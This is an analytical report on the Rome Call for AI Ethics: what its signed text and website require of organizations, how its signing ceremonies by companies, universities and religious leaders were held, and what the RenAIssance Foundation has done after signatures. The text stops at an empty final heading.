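# How organizations sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and what follows

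## What the Rome Call says and what it requires of organizations

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short, voluntary statement of principles for artificial intelligence. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued it in Rome on 28 February 2020. Companies, universities, religious bodies and civil society groups have since signed it. The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican non-profit, coordinates the effort.

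The Academy dates from 1994, and the pope chooses its members. Its traditional subjects are abortion and prenatal diagnosis, euthanasia and palliative care, and stem cells. Three days before the signing, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then its president, explained why it had turned to computing, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). Pope Francis had asked the Academy to widen its idea of "human life" and to reflect on new technologies, and it took up robotics in 2019 and AI in 2020. Paglia said "those directly concerned" had also invited the Academy to address these questions. The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) reported that he traced the partnership to his friendships with the leaders of the technology companies.

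Five people signed first: Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and Paola Pisano, the minister of innovation, for the Italian government. Kahn's *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (2020) also counts David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, as a signatory. The organizers' press release, posted on their website as *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (Rome Call, 2022), lists Sassoli only as a participant in the ceremony.

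### The text that organizations sign

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has an introduction and three parts, titled Ethics, Education and Rights. Paglia told reporters that it was "not an official text of the Academy" but a document of shared commitments that the Academy proposed to others. The Holy See Press Office nevertheless includes it in its index of Academy documents, *Pontifical Academy for Life*.

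The Ethics part starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and applies its ban on discrimination to algorithms. It says technological progress must include every human being, aim at the good of each, and care for the planet. Its more specific requirements are that people know when they are interacting with a machine and that nobody use AI to exploit people, especially the vulnerable. The Education part covers curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology, lifelong learning for the elderly (with offline services during the transition), and AI tools for people with disabilities. The Rights part, which covers law and design, suggests a "duty of explanation" for automated decisions and supports new regulation of high-risk technologies, giving facial recognition as the only example.

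In the operative sentence, near the end of the Rights part, "the sponsors of the call express their desire to work together", nationally and internationally, to promote "algor-ethics", a coined term for the ethical use of AI as defined by six principles. Rome Call's *The call*, on the organizers' website, summarizes the same principles in noticeably different words.

| Principle | Signed text | Website summary |
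|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | "AI systems must be understandable to all" |
| Inclusion | "the needs of all human beings must be taken into consideration", with benefits and room to develop for each person | Systems "must not discriminate against anyone" |
| Responsibility ("Accountability" on the website) | Those who design and deploy AI "must proceed with responsibility and transparency" | Someone must always take responsibility "for what a machine does" |
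| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias" | "AI systems must not follow or create biases" |
| Reliability | "AI systems must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" |
| Security and privacy | "AI systems must work securely and respect the privacy of users" | Systems "must be secure and respect the privacy of users" |

The signed text often uses "must", but seldom with an organization as the subject. AI systems must be explainable, technology must serve people, and regulations must protect the weak. Of the six principles, only responsibility places a duty on identifiable people, the designers and deployers of AI. Impartiality is a command addressed to no one in particular. Some sentences have "we" as their subject, but it is unclear who "we" are. One of these sentences comes close to a practical obligation, that developers adopt ethics by design "from the very beginning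 of each algorithm's development". The text describes the duty of explanation only as something that it will be essential "to consider".

The Rome Call uses the phrase "express their desire" for the people who signed it. It does not contain the word "signatory" or the verb "commit". Even the word "sponsors" may not refer to them, because the press release issued at the time applied it only to the Academy.

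The text also contains no deadline, measure of compliance, duty to report, sanction or procedure for leaving. When the Call appeared, Kahn expected complaints that the principles were vague and lacked enforcement, like those made about earlier AI charters. The Next Web objected that the document encouraged new regulation but proposed no mechanism for it and no limit on facial recognition, and argued that such pledges need independent external oversight. Six years later, Pope Leo XIV (2026) made a similar point about AI ethics in general. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, he told a meeting organized by the Academy that many of the right principles are already known, and that the need now is for institutions that can put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability.

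Paglia said he wanted to start a movement and offer a first attempt at a common ethical language, which is more modest than a code of conduct. Loose wording makes it easier for a software company, a UN agency and a government to sign the same document. But the organizers have since described the signature in much firmer terms. On the website, signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. When the network equipment maker Cisco joined, the Holy See Press Office (2024) wrote that signatories "commit to follow what the Rome Call principles dictate". When the software company Salesforce signed, the Rome Call (2025) organizers quoted Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's new president, who said the signing was about "translating ethics into practice" and not only about stating abstract principles. Companies in such announcements presumably know how the organizers describe their promise,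 which gives that description some moral weight. However, the wording is the organizers' own, and the text the companies signed is less demanding.

### The joining requirements

A separate web page, the Rome Call's *Join Us*, sets terms for organizations, opening with four criteria for candidates. A candidate should have the size, credibility and impact to speed up AI ethics in strategic sectors such as technology, food safety, health, education or research. It should be in a position to lead international debate by advocating the principles. It should have shown over time, through concrete actions, that it wants to invest in AI ethics. And it should not have adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles.

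The last two criteria both concern past conduct, but only the ban on incompatible policies and actions would exclude a candidate for something it had done. The ban covers conduct before joining. The page does not specify who applies it, on what evidence, or what happens if a signatory later adopts an incompatible policy.

Next come four joining requirements. Only one of them has a clear counterpart in the signed text.

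| Joining requirement | Nearest passage in the signed text |
|---|---|
| Make concrete commitments to apply the principles | A hope, in the introduction, of "encouraging real commitment in a range of practical scenarios" |
| Promote the principles in the organization's strategic areas, and involve partners as potential signatories | The desire to work together to promote algorethics; nothing on recruiting others |
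| Commit to report its initiatives, according to the principles of transparency and accountability | None |
| Give visibility to the Rome Call in its areas of action | None; the text wants human rights, not the Rome Call itself, at the centre of public debate |

The reporting requirement is the most important one for anyone who wants to compare a signatory's conduct with its promises, but it appears only on the web page. The signed text's principle of responsibility, which includes the word "transparency", is a poor basis for it because that principle concerns how people design and deploy AI. The duty of explanation is also a poor basis, since it concerns what an individual can learn about an algorithm's decision. The requirement on the web page covers "initiatives", so a signatory could satisfy it by listing training courses and ethics boards, without mentioning a harmful product or an abandoned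 safeguard. The page specifies no recipient, format or interval for the reports and doesn't require signatories to publish them.

The joining requirements also omit parts of the Call. The page refers to "the principles laid out in the Call", which most naturally means the six principles. An organization could therefore meet all four requirements and do nothing about school curricula, services for the elderly or the environment, which take up a good part of the signed text.

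In return, the organizers offer the chance to join officially, a place in a network of like-minded organizations, and visibility for the endorsement on the Rome Call website. They do not offer a certificate or seal of compliance.

No public document appears to show that signatories formally accept the page's terms. The signed text predates the Foundation and refers to no further conditions, and the website's description of signatories' commitments mentions following the principles but not reporting. The Roya Institute (2026), a human rights organization that joined in January 2026, committed itself "within its capacity" to taking part in global conversations on AI ethics, raising public awareness, and working with partners against discrimination. These commitments overlap with promotion and visibility, but its notice mentions neither reporting nor the "Join Us" terms. Organizations may accept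 those terms in private correspondence, but outsiders cannot hold signatories to unpublished commitments.

The terms apply only to organizations. Individuals can also support the Rome Call, and a later brochure edition of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) invites readers to sign "as an organization or as an individual (endorser)". The website lists individual endorsers in a separate table, Rome Call's *Endorsers*, with each person's nationality, affiliation and role. Its nineteen entries are mostly academics, with a few physicians and managers. One endorser is the global head of the Infosys Knowledge Institute, the research arm of an Indian technology company, but that endorsement does not make Infosys a signatory. The terminology can be confusing because the "Join Us" page uses "endorsing" to mean signing by organizations.

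### What a breach of the transparency principle would take

Suppose a signatory sells banks a neural network that scores loan applicants. The network rejects an applicant, who asks why, and the company answers that nobody can explain the decision. This looks like the kind of case the transparency principle is meant for: "in principle, AI systems must be explainable".

The company could reply in several ways. "In principle" can mean "as a firm rule", but it can also mean "in theory", and on the second reading a system passes if a specialist with full access and enough time could work out its behaviour. Kahn pointed out on the day of the signing that the document does not specify whether a system has to be explainable to its creators, its users, the people its output affects, or all of them. If it only has to be explainable to engineers, internal technical documentation might be enough. The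 document also leaves open how detailed the explanation must be. A general account of which data the model uses is an explanation of a sort, though it would not tell the applicant why this application failed.

The applicant's best argument comes from outside the principle. Earlier in the Rights part, the Rome Call says that automated systems must be able to give individuals "information on the logic behind the algorithms used to make decisions". This makes clear that the explanation is meant for individuals such as the applicant. But the sentence elaborates the duty of explanation, which the Call only proposes for consideration, and the six principles that define algorethics do not repeat it. The company could also argue that it expressed a desire to promote explainable AI and still has that desire.

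A company would therefore clearly breach the signed wording only by doing something close to openly repudiating it, such as deliberately building its systems so that no one could ever explain them, or campaigning against explainability. But if AI systems must be "understandable to all", as the website puts it, the loan model fails, and so does practically every product that contains a large neural network. Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan ethicist who helped to present the Rome Call, conceded the technical problem at the briefing before the signing: "the most efficient algorithms are the ones we understand the least". Both wordings are therefore of little use to an outside reviewer trying to tell which signatories comply.

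### Paglia on the cost of signing

Paglia presented signing as expensive. In the English version of his remarks on the Rome Call website (*Speeches*), endorsing the initiative involves "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment" when signatories develop and distribute their products. In the press release's translation of what seems to be the same remark, this applies only to "the industries that sign". Three days earlier, Paglia had more cautiously described partners as "confirming their own practices" and willing to pay any costs that might result.

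Neither the signed text nor the joining requirements oblige an organization to spend money. The signed text has no provision on budgets, staff or products. The joining requirements include promotion and reporting, which would take some staff time, and "concrete commitments", which could be costly but which each organization chooses for itself.

Statements by IBM and Cisco suggest that they expected to change little. IBM noted that its own Principles for Trust and Transparency already proposed the same six principles. Vatican News (2024) reported that Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, called the Rome Call's principles "in line with Cisco's core belief" about trust in technology. These statements show that a company can sign believing it already complies, but they are self-descriptions and don't establish whether either company later spent money because of its signature.

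Companies would incur real costs by turning away business. Kelly said at the signing that IBM did not hand its technology to just anyone who would pay for it. Kahn observed, however, that neither IBM nor Microsoft had said whether it would police the AI applications that customers ran on its cloud services, and that Microsoft had recently won a large Pentagon cloud contract. The Rome Call has no rule on policing customers' applications. Such a rule would have given Paglia's remark some substance. Without one, the remark is best read as an expectation about companies that take the principles seriously.

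### The Hiroshima addendum

The 2020 text predates the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). In July 2024, Benanti presented a supplement on generative AI at a meeting in Hiroshima where religious leaders signed the Rome Call. The supplement, Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, gives each of the six principles a new application.

Transparency changes the most, from explaining how a system works to ensuring that users can immediately recognize machine-generated content, however realistic. This is closer to the 2020 sentence about knowing when one is dealing with a machine. Accountability now requires standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content, and a reliable method of tracing its history. Inclusion requires the tools to respect the range of human cultures, traditions and languages. The entries on impartiality, reliability,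 and security and privacy mostly apply the old principles to generated content and powerful systems. The text closes with a request that developers, suppliers and users act responsibly and consider the long-term environmental and social effects.

The new transparency principle would be much easier to breach than the old one. A company would have a hard time claiming compliance if it released a video generator whose output had no label or other visible sign of its origin.

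Earlier signatories do not appear to be obliged to follow the addendum. It mentions "the ethical commitment of signatories" in general terms, but a copy that preserves its headings, *Hiroshima Addendum*, has no signature block and no clause that extends it to organizations that had already joined. According to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), on the first day of the meeting Benanti "presented" the addendum, and IBM renewed its commitment to the Rome Call, with no mention of the addendum. The Press Office's release for the second day, also titled *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), reports that the religious leaders signed the Rome Call and does not mention the addendum. The co-host's page, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), lists the Rome Call, the addendum and an appeal for peace as three separate documents.

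AsiaNews' *Religions and Big Tech in Hiroshima for an ethics of artificial intelligence* provides the best evidence for a closer link, describing the addendum as a new text that would complement the Rome Call. But a text can complement the Rome Call without amending it, and the Vatican's index of Academy documents lists the Rome Call without the addendum. In early December 2026, the news on the Rome Call home page ran to mid-November and included no revised text. An organization that joins now presumably still signs the 2020 wording.

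## How signing ceremonies are arranged

Most public information about signings comes from the organizers' press releases and from news items by the organizations that signed or hosted. These are good evidence that a signing took place, and usually of who signed, where and on whose behalf. The exceptions are a few advance notices, which show only what the hosts planned. Because nearly all of these sources were published within weeks of the signing, they don't show whether an organization later changed how it builds or uses AI.

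### The founding event

The signing on 28 February 2020 closed a congress in Rome called "RenAIssance. For a Human-centric Artificial Intelligence". Paglia read out a speech that Pope Francis had prepared. The Rome Call organizers later posted short statements by Paglia, Smith, Kelly, Qu and Sassoli, but none by Pisano, who signed for Italy. They also posted Sassoli's statement a second time under Benanti's name, evidently by mistake.

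It is not entirely clear whom Pisano signed for. The organizers' press release names the Italian government, while the Rome Call home page names the Ministry of Innovation, "part of the Italian Government". The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* lists Pisano only as the former minister. A later Italian government might feel bound by a promise from the state, but probably not by one from a former minister.

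### Companies

Each company that joined later had its own ceremony. Chuck Robbins signed for Cisco in Rome on 24 April 2024, after Pope Francis received the company's delegation in an audience, according to the Vatican's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chip designer Qualcomm, signed at the Academy on 13 June 2025, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Sabastian Niles, the president and chief legal officer of Salesforce, signed there on 27 October 2025.

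The Qualcomm and Salesforce press releases mention no papal audience. There probably was none, since organizers would be unlikely to leave out a meeting with the pope. In the Qualcomm release, Paglia cited Pope Leo XIV's remark that AI is one of the defining challenges of our time.

All three releases have the same structure. The Academy's current or former president welcomes the company, the executive makes a statement, and background paragraphs describe the Rome Call, the Foundation and the company. The paragraph on the Rome Call is nearly identical in each release. It contains the strongest promise, that signatories "commit to follow" the principles, while the executives' statements use softer language.

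| Company | What the executive said about its AI | Specific action, date or product |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | The principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology needs a foundation of trust | None |
| Qualcomm | Joining reinforces "our commitment to developing reliable and secure AI technologies" and complements the company's Responsible AI Principles | No action, date or product; the Responsible AI Principles already existed |
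| Salesforce | Joining deepens its commitment to "trusted and ethical AI at every stage of development, deployment, and application" | Agentforce, its AI agent product, as an example of a "trusted" innovation; no action or date |

The background paragraphs mention a few other products and programmes, including Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips and a Cisco training scheme that has taught more than 20 million people, but neither company connected these to the Rome Call.

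The words "align", "reinforcing", "complements" and "deepening" all present the signature as a continuation of the company's existing work. Niles came closest to making a claim an outsider could test, because "every stage" is a definite scope and Agentforce is a real product. But Niles gave no standard for Agentforce to meet and called it trusted already. According to the Rome Call release, Niles also looked forward to "ensuring that trust keeps pace with innovation", which is hard to measure.

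The organizers require "concrete commitments" from those who join, and a signing would be a natural occasion to announce one, but none of the three companies did. Their press releases also don't mention a board's approval or a new company policy. These omissions are partly understandable, since a press release is an odd place for an engineering plan and lawyers have good reasons to keep such statements general.

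The Academy's representatives spoke more about the future, but were no more specific. Paglia said that "from now on" the organizers would look at how Cisco's existing commitment could grow together with the Call's principles. Benanti listed requirements for ethical AI, including unbiased training data, access to computing infrastructure and transparent systems, but did not assign any of these to Cisco. Pegoraro said that companies like Salesforce were "ideally positioned to develop concrete solutions", which leaves open whether Salesforce agreed to develop any.

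Qualcomm (2025) also posted the announcement on its own website, opening with the same quotation from Paglia.

### Universities

Universities have signed individually and as a group. Sapienza University of Rome is the earliest example with a detailed public programme. Sapienza (2020) announced that its rector, Eugenio Gaudio, would formalize its participation on 30 October 2020 in the university's Senate Hall, with Paglia present and a live stream for those not in the room. The planned speakers included Benanti, Andrea Ciucci for the Academy, and the director of the computer science department.

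A ceremony can also be added to an event that was happening anyway. The Spanish university Comillas held a three-day bioethics seminar in March 2023, and Pegoraro, then the Academy's chancellor, took part. On the last day, a vice-rector, Federico de Montalvo, signed the Rome Call "by delegation of the rector" (Comillas, 2023), an unusually clear statement of the signer's authority.

The largest university signing took place at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana on 27 October 2022, at the end of a summit that the Academy, IBM and the university organized. Thirty-six universities sent representatives, but only eight signed, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The eight were Notre Dame and the University of Florida from the United States, Navarra and Schiller International from Spain, the University of Johannesburg, Chuo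 in Japan, SWPS in Poland and the Catholic University of Croatia.

Paglia and Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, spoke first, followed by a leader from each of the eight universities. A provost or other senior official can sign in place of a university's head, as provost Joseph Glover did for the University of Florida.

Università Cattolica, an Italian university that took part in the summit, wrote that "the universities present signed", which would mean all 36. The Lab's count of eight is much more credible, because the Lab hosted the summit and listed the signatories by name, and the University of Notre Dame had named the same eight in its advance notice. Attendance at a Rome Call event is therefore not reliable evidence that an organization signed.

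The universities' announcements were a little more specific than the companies'. The University of Florida (2022) said it was joining a network whose members would share best practices, tools and educational content, and would meet regularly. Participants at the summit also suggested creating a common catalogue of courses and jointly asking accrediting bodies to include AI ethics in required curricula. These were ideas from a brainstorming session, and the universities set no dates for them.

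IBM, which had signed in 2020, helped to organize the summit, and Francesca Rossi, its global leader for AI ethics, was one of the hosts on stage. IBM was visibly meeting the joining requirement on promotion and recruitment. This is almost the only kind of conduct that accounts of ceremonies can document, and it has no bearing on how IBM's own AI systems work.

Signatories also differ on what they have promised. Florida wrote that signing "indicates a commitment to the principles". Comillas wrote that signatories "pledged to ask for" AI that serves people and respects human dignity, a pledge to advocate that an organization could keep without developing or using AI. The strongest wording of the three is in the account of the January 2023 signing that FAO posted, which describes the Call as binding its signatories "to comply with its principles".

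### Religious leaders

That signing, on 10 January 2023, brought Jewish and Muslim leaders to the Vatican. The RenAIssance Foundation promoted it with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace (an Islamic body in the United Arab Emirates) and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations. FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023) describes the order of events. Paglia, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah opened the meeting, and the Forum's president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, sent a video message. Benanti then gave a keynote speech, and the leaders signed.

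Pope Francis received the delegation afterwards. He described the Rome Call as potentially a "useful tool for a common dialogue". Speaking about asylum seekers, he said it was unacceptable to entrust a decision on a human being's life and fate to an algorithm. After the audience, Microsoft, IBM and FAO renewed their pledges. In the second part of the day, academics and a former Spanish foreign minister gave talks, and a joint declaration from the three religions was then read.

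This event is well documented, but there is still some doubt about who signed. Three days beforehand, *AI Ethics* (De Persis, 2023), a notice on the Rome Call website, announced that representatives of all three Abrahamic religions would sign. On the day, Paglia spoke of "the signing of the Rome Call by Jewish and Muslim religious leaders". Paglia had already signed in 2020, so the Catholic signature may have been a repeat, or the organizers may have counted the earlier one.

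The RenAIssance Foundation published the speeches of the pope and the three organizations' leaders at this event, along with the press release, a video and the joint declaration. It published less about every company's signing, for which the public record is mostly a single press release.

Archbishop Justin Welby's signing was closer to the companies' format. The then Archbishop of Canterbury signed at the Academy's headquarters on 30 April 2024, six days after Cisco, according to Vatican News' *Archbishop of Canterbury Justin Welby endorses Rome Call for AI ethics*. Welby led the worldwide Anglican Communion but signed only on behalf of the Church of England, so his signature does not cover the other Anglican churches. He said that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers". He announced nothing about the Church of England's use of AI.

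Paglia had announced at the January 2023 event that leaders of Eastern religions would sign in Japan that July. They signed a year later than planned, in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, the second day of a meeting that Religions for Peace Japan organized with the three partners from 2023. According to the Holy See Press Office, participants were to hear from a survivor of the atomic bomb, walk to the Peace Memorial Park and lay wreaths. A flute quartet would then introduce the signing, and a member of each religion would make a brief statement.

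The Holy See Press Office counted sixteen new signatories, eleven religions, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. Participants included Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders. Representatives of the Japanese government, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco watched the signing. The organizing partners appealed for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. Pope Francis sent a message instead of traveling to Hiroshima. In it he asked participants to show that they were "united in asking for a proactive commitment to protect human dignity", according to Catholic News Service's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*.

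The pope's phrase fairly describes what a religious leader's signature does. Most religious bodies do not develop AI systems, so their main contribution is to ask others to behave well.

The Press Office called the Rome Call platform "representative of most people on the planet". It based this on a Pew Research Center figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition, and on its own statement that leaders of "all major religions" had signed. The conclusion does not follow, because Pew's figure covers how people identify themselves, and most religions have no single leader who can sign for every believer. A day earlier, the Press Office had written more carefully of sixteen leaders representing "most of the World Religions".

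### Organizations without a known ceremony

Smaller organizations often appear on the Rome Call website with no press release. The RenAIssance Foundation added five entries: GEDAI on 21 October 2025, the Ursuline Academy of Dallas on 11 November, the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute on 4 December, and both the Roya Institute and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (I.M.A.M.), a Muslim organization, on 29 January 2026.

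Two of the five published their own accounts. The Roya Institute wrote that it "officially joined" in January 2026, and I.M.A.M. wrote that it "formally joined" on 20 January, nine days before its website entry. Neither mentioned a ceremony, a signer or a representative of the Academy. For the Ursuline Academy, a Catholic girls' school in Texas, the website entry appears to be the only public record that it joined, and the entry does not show whether there was an event.

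An organization can have a ceremony that the Rome Call website never reports as news. Comillas signed in front of the Academy's chancellor in March 2023, a month missing from the list of monthly archives beside De Persis's notice. The list also skips November 2025, December 2025 and January 2026, so the organizers apparently published no news when four of these five organizations were added, but that doesn't show whether they had ceremonies. For Roya and I.M.A.M., the better evidence is that neither has publicized one, since a small organization would have every reason to publicize a signing at the Vatican.

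These entries suggest that the organizers either read their admission criterion of size and impact generously or treat it as an aspiration. A single school can be credible and can teach its students about AI, but it seems unlikely to meet that criterion.

The small organizations were more explicit about their plans than the large companies. I.M.A.M. committed to contributing to ethical dialogue, supporting education and public awareness, and working with civil society and academic partners "within our capacity". Roya's list was similar. These plans are modest and have no dates, but they at least describe activities.

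### How many organizations have signed

The organizers do not publish a current total of signatories. Their website lists organizations by category, so readers have to count the entries to get a number.

Such a count would depend on whether one counts signatures or faiths, since the sixteen signatories at Hiroshima were leaders from eleven religions. It would also depend on whether one includes individuals. The Cisco and Qualcomm releases list "individuals" along with companies and universities among those who had already signed, but the website keeps individual endorsers in a separate table. That table exists in two versions. The one on the RenAIssance Foundation's *Supporters* page has twenty names instead of nineteen; the extra one is Ines Caloisi of Ethic AI. It also has a string of random letters where a subtitle should be. Relying on these lists for an exact figure would be unwise.

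Dates also need care, because an entry's date is the day someone posted it. I.M.A.M.'s entry is dated more than a week after it joined, and the press release for the founding event is dated February 2022, two years after the event.

As of 5 December 2026, Salesforce's was still the latest signing reported in the news items on the Rome Call home page, and Roya and I.M.A.M. were the latest organizations with a public joining date. More may have joined since, because the organizers added Roya and I.M.A.M. without posting a news item.

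Some later signings in Rome and elsewhere are easy to confuse with new signings of the Rome Call. On 16 July 2026, at the end of a three-day Vatican summit on AI security risks, experts signed a declaration on limits for AI and nuclear arms, according to Catholic World Report's *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration on limits for AI* (2026). That declaration is separate from the Rome Call. In November 2026, the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, which were already partners, signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI ethics.

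## What the RenAIssance Foundation does after a signature

The organizers ask signatories to report their initiatives, and the RenAIssance Foundation would be the obvious body to receive the reports. But its public record mostly covers finding new signatories, holding events and forming partnerships.

### Legal status, officers and funding

Pope Francis established the Foundation on 12 April 2021, on Paglia's proposal, more than a year after the first signatures. According to its own web page, the Foundation has "public canonical juridical personality", a status in Church law for bodies that Church authorities set up to act in the Church's name. This makes it a legal person separate from the Academy, able to hold money and sign agreements. But in practice there is little separation, because the Foundation has its seat at the Academy, in Vatican City, and is an "instrumental entity" of the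 Academy, meaning it exists to carry out the Academy's work. It is also on the Vatican's register of non-profit organizations.

The Foundation's general aim is to support the Academy's reflection on how new technologies affect human life. It promotes discussion of AI among people with scientific, church, cultural, business or professional experience, encourages research, and works with international bodies, states, universities and companies to spread the Rome Call. It also raises money for these activities. Supervising signatories is not one of its stated purposes, and the founders would probably have listed it if they had wanted the Foundation to do it. Working with companies could still, in principle, include reviewing what they do.

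In March 2025 the Foundation's page listed five people: Paglia as president, Benanti as scientific director, Andrea Ciucci as coordinator of the secretariat, Davide De Persis as project manager and Elisabetta Curzel for communication. None of these titles suggests responsibility for reviewing signatories. De Persis posts the entries for new signatories, including the latest in the Foundation's *civil society* listing, which date from January 2026. Posting an entry is the only publicly visible routine step after a signature.

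Renzo Pegoraro, who trained in medicine and moral theology and had been the Academy's chancellor since 2011, became its president in May 2025, according to the Berkley Center's *Renzo Pegoraro*. The release on Qualcomm's signing that June called Paglia "President Emeritus" of both the Academy and the Foundation. In their October release on Salesforce's signing, the Rome Call organizers called Pegoraro "the new President" of both. Neither release gave a date for the change at the Foundation, but the Academy's president seems to serve as the Foundation's president too.

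Ciucci also holds senior posts in both bodies. This makes it hard to tell which body is acting, and the organizers' publicity does little to clarify it. The Vatican's copy of the Salesforce release, for example, has both names at the top. In a January 2023 notice, the Holy See Press Office gave the two bodies separate roles: the Academy issued the Rome Call, and the Foundation "furthered" it.

The Foundation asks for donations by bank transfer. Its page lists donating as an alternative to signing and spreading the Rome Call, not as a condition of signing. Neither that page nor the Foundation's mission report names a donor or includes financial accounts, so it is unclear whether any signatories are donors. This would matter if the Foundation ever took on a supervisory role, because a body that relied on technology companies for income would be in a poor position to criticize them.

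Some signatories have helped the Foundation in other ways. IBM helped organize the university summit at Notre Dame, and Microsoft's president promoted the Foundation's video. This help is not evidence that either company gave the Foundation money.

### The mission report for 2022–2023

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report*, which covers October 2022 to October 2023, lists getting organizations to sign among the Foundation's tasks and calls it "a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design". This implies that signing leads an organization to build ethics into its systems from the start. The report includes plenty of evidence that organizations signed, but no evidence about what they built afterward.

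| Date | Activity the Foundation counts | Details it gives |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2022 | A promotional video in three chapters | Brad Smith shared it on personal social media accounts, with "thousands of views" |
| October 2022 | The university summit at Notre Dame | More than 130 representatives of 40 institutions; eight universities signed |
| January 2023 | The interreligious signing at the Vatican | Three religious leaders signed; a papal audience and expert lectures |
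| April 2023 | The study centre's first paper | On AI and other new technologies in the management of migration |
| September 2023 | A meeting of Latin American university deans with Pope Francis | The deans signed the Rome Call; no names or total |
| October 2023 | Benanti's appointment to a UN advisory body on AI | The body's size, membership and timetable |

The list overstates the Foundation's work in places. The video came out months before the report's period, and the UN Secretary-General, not the Foundation, appointed Benanti. The figures are also not entirely reliable. The Foundation counted 28 universities at Notre Dame, while the summit's host counted 36, though both name the same eight signatories.

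In the report, the Foundation names three people who signed at the Vatican in January 2023: Paglia, Rabbi Weisz, and Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who represented Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah. Paglia appears as a signatory in both 2020 and 2023.

The study centre's work comes closest to examining AI in use. Simona Bonini Baldini wrote the April 2023 paper, whose Italian title refers to the migrant's "digital shadow". For a second part, the Foundation was contacting institutions it wanted to interview about AI in this sensitive field, including Germany's federal office for migration and refugees, the Immigration Policy Lab, and AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. The Foundation could have asked signatories similar questions about their own systems, but the report mentions no such project.

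The report does not describe any signatory applying the principles, for example by changing a product or refusing a customer. Microsoft, IBM and FAO appear in it only as promoters, organizers or guests at events.

Signatories may have taken action or sent the Foundation information that the document does not mention. The document covers the Foundation's activities, and the joining requirements do not oblige anyone to publish signatories' reports. Still, the Foundation describes signing as a lever, so it would have had good reason to include an example of signing leading to change, if it had one.

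### The first anniversary and later renewals

The first anniversary fell about six weeks before the Foundation was established, so the Academy marked it with Microsoft, IBM and FAO. FAO (2021) published their statements on 26 February 2021. Paglia said that the "family" of signatories had grown, that the Academy was seeking "further accessions by strategic actors", and that it was in contact with the monotheistic religions. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed nearly two years later.

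The other three spoke mostly about their general approach to AI. FAO's head, Qu Dongyu, said the organization used "ethical AI" in its work on food and agriculture. Smith said the Rome Call helped to promote a thoughtful and inclusive conversation about AI and society. Darío Gil of IBM was the most specific, listing the company's internal governance measures. Nobody compared the situation in 2021 with 2020, or named a change an organization had made because it signed. A year is a short time to change a large organization, but nobody set goals for the next anniversary either.

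The anniversary release includes no statement from the Italian government, though Paglia mentioned Italy's innovation minister as one of the first signers.

Microsoft, IBM and FAO renewed their pledges at the Vatican on 10 January 2023, again without Italy. According to the press release that FAO posted, they confirmed their commitment to design and implement AI that follows the Rome Call's principles. In the remarks it quotes, only Gil explicitly reaffirmed that commitment, saying that IBM was "proud to reaffirm" it. Smith called for "a strong commitment to high ethical standards" as AI advanced, without mentioning the Rome Call. Máximo Torero Cullen, FAO's chief economist, said that FAO was honoured to be one of the first signatories and congratulated the religious leaders. Smith and Torero may have said more on the day, but none of the published quotations makes a new commitment or describes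 the three years since the first signing.

IBM renewed its commitment again at Hiroshima in July 2024, where Gil represented the company. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics* describes "past signees like IBM" renewing their commitment while leaders of Eastern religions signed for the first time.

Both the 2023 and 2024 renewals took place at events for new signatories. They were useful for recruitment, because religious leaders who were about to sign could see that large companies still supported the Rome Call. They also show that IBM, in particular, was willing to keep associating itself with the document, but they are weak evidence that the companies kept their commitments.

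### Whether signatories have met to compare progress

There is no public evidence that signatories have met as a group to compare their progress. The anniversary produced separate statements, and the meetings at the Vatican and in Hiroshima centred on new signatures. The Notre Dame summit had the most suitable format because universities discussed courses and tools there, but most of them had not signed, and the rest were signing that day and had no progress to compare.

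*Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, refers to an undated high-level gathering at the Vatican with the United Nations, leading technology companies, and academic and religious institutions. The description fits the January 2023 event, and the stated subject was the ethics of emerging technologies in general.

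On 5 December 2026, the home page of the RenAIssance Foundation's Rome Call website displayed ten news items, the oldest announcing the 2024 Hiroshima meeting. Five were about signings. The other five, all from 2026, were about partnerships, conferences and a call for papers. None reported a meeting about signatories' performance. The foundation may hold such meetings privately, but it publicizes even a single speaker's place on a panel, so it would probably also mention a meeting of Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce.

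### Agreements and meetings in 2026

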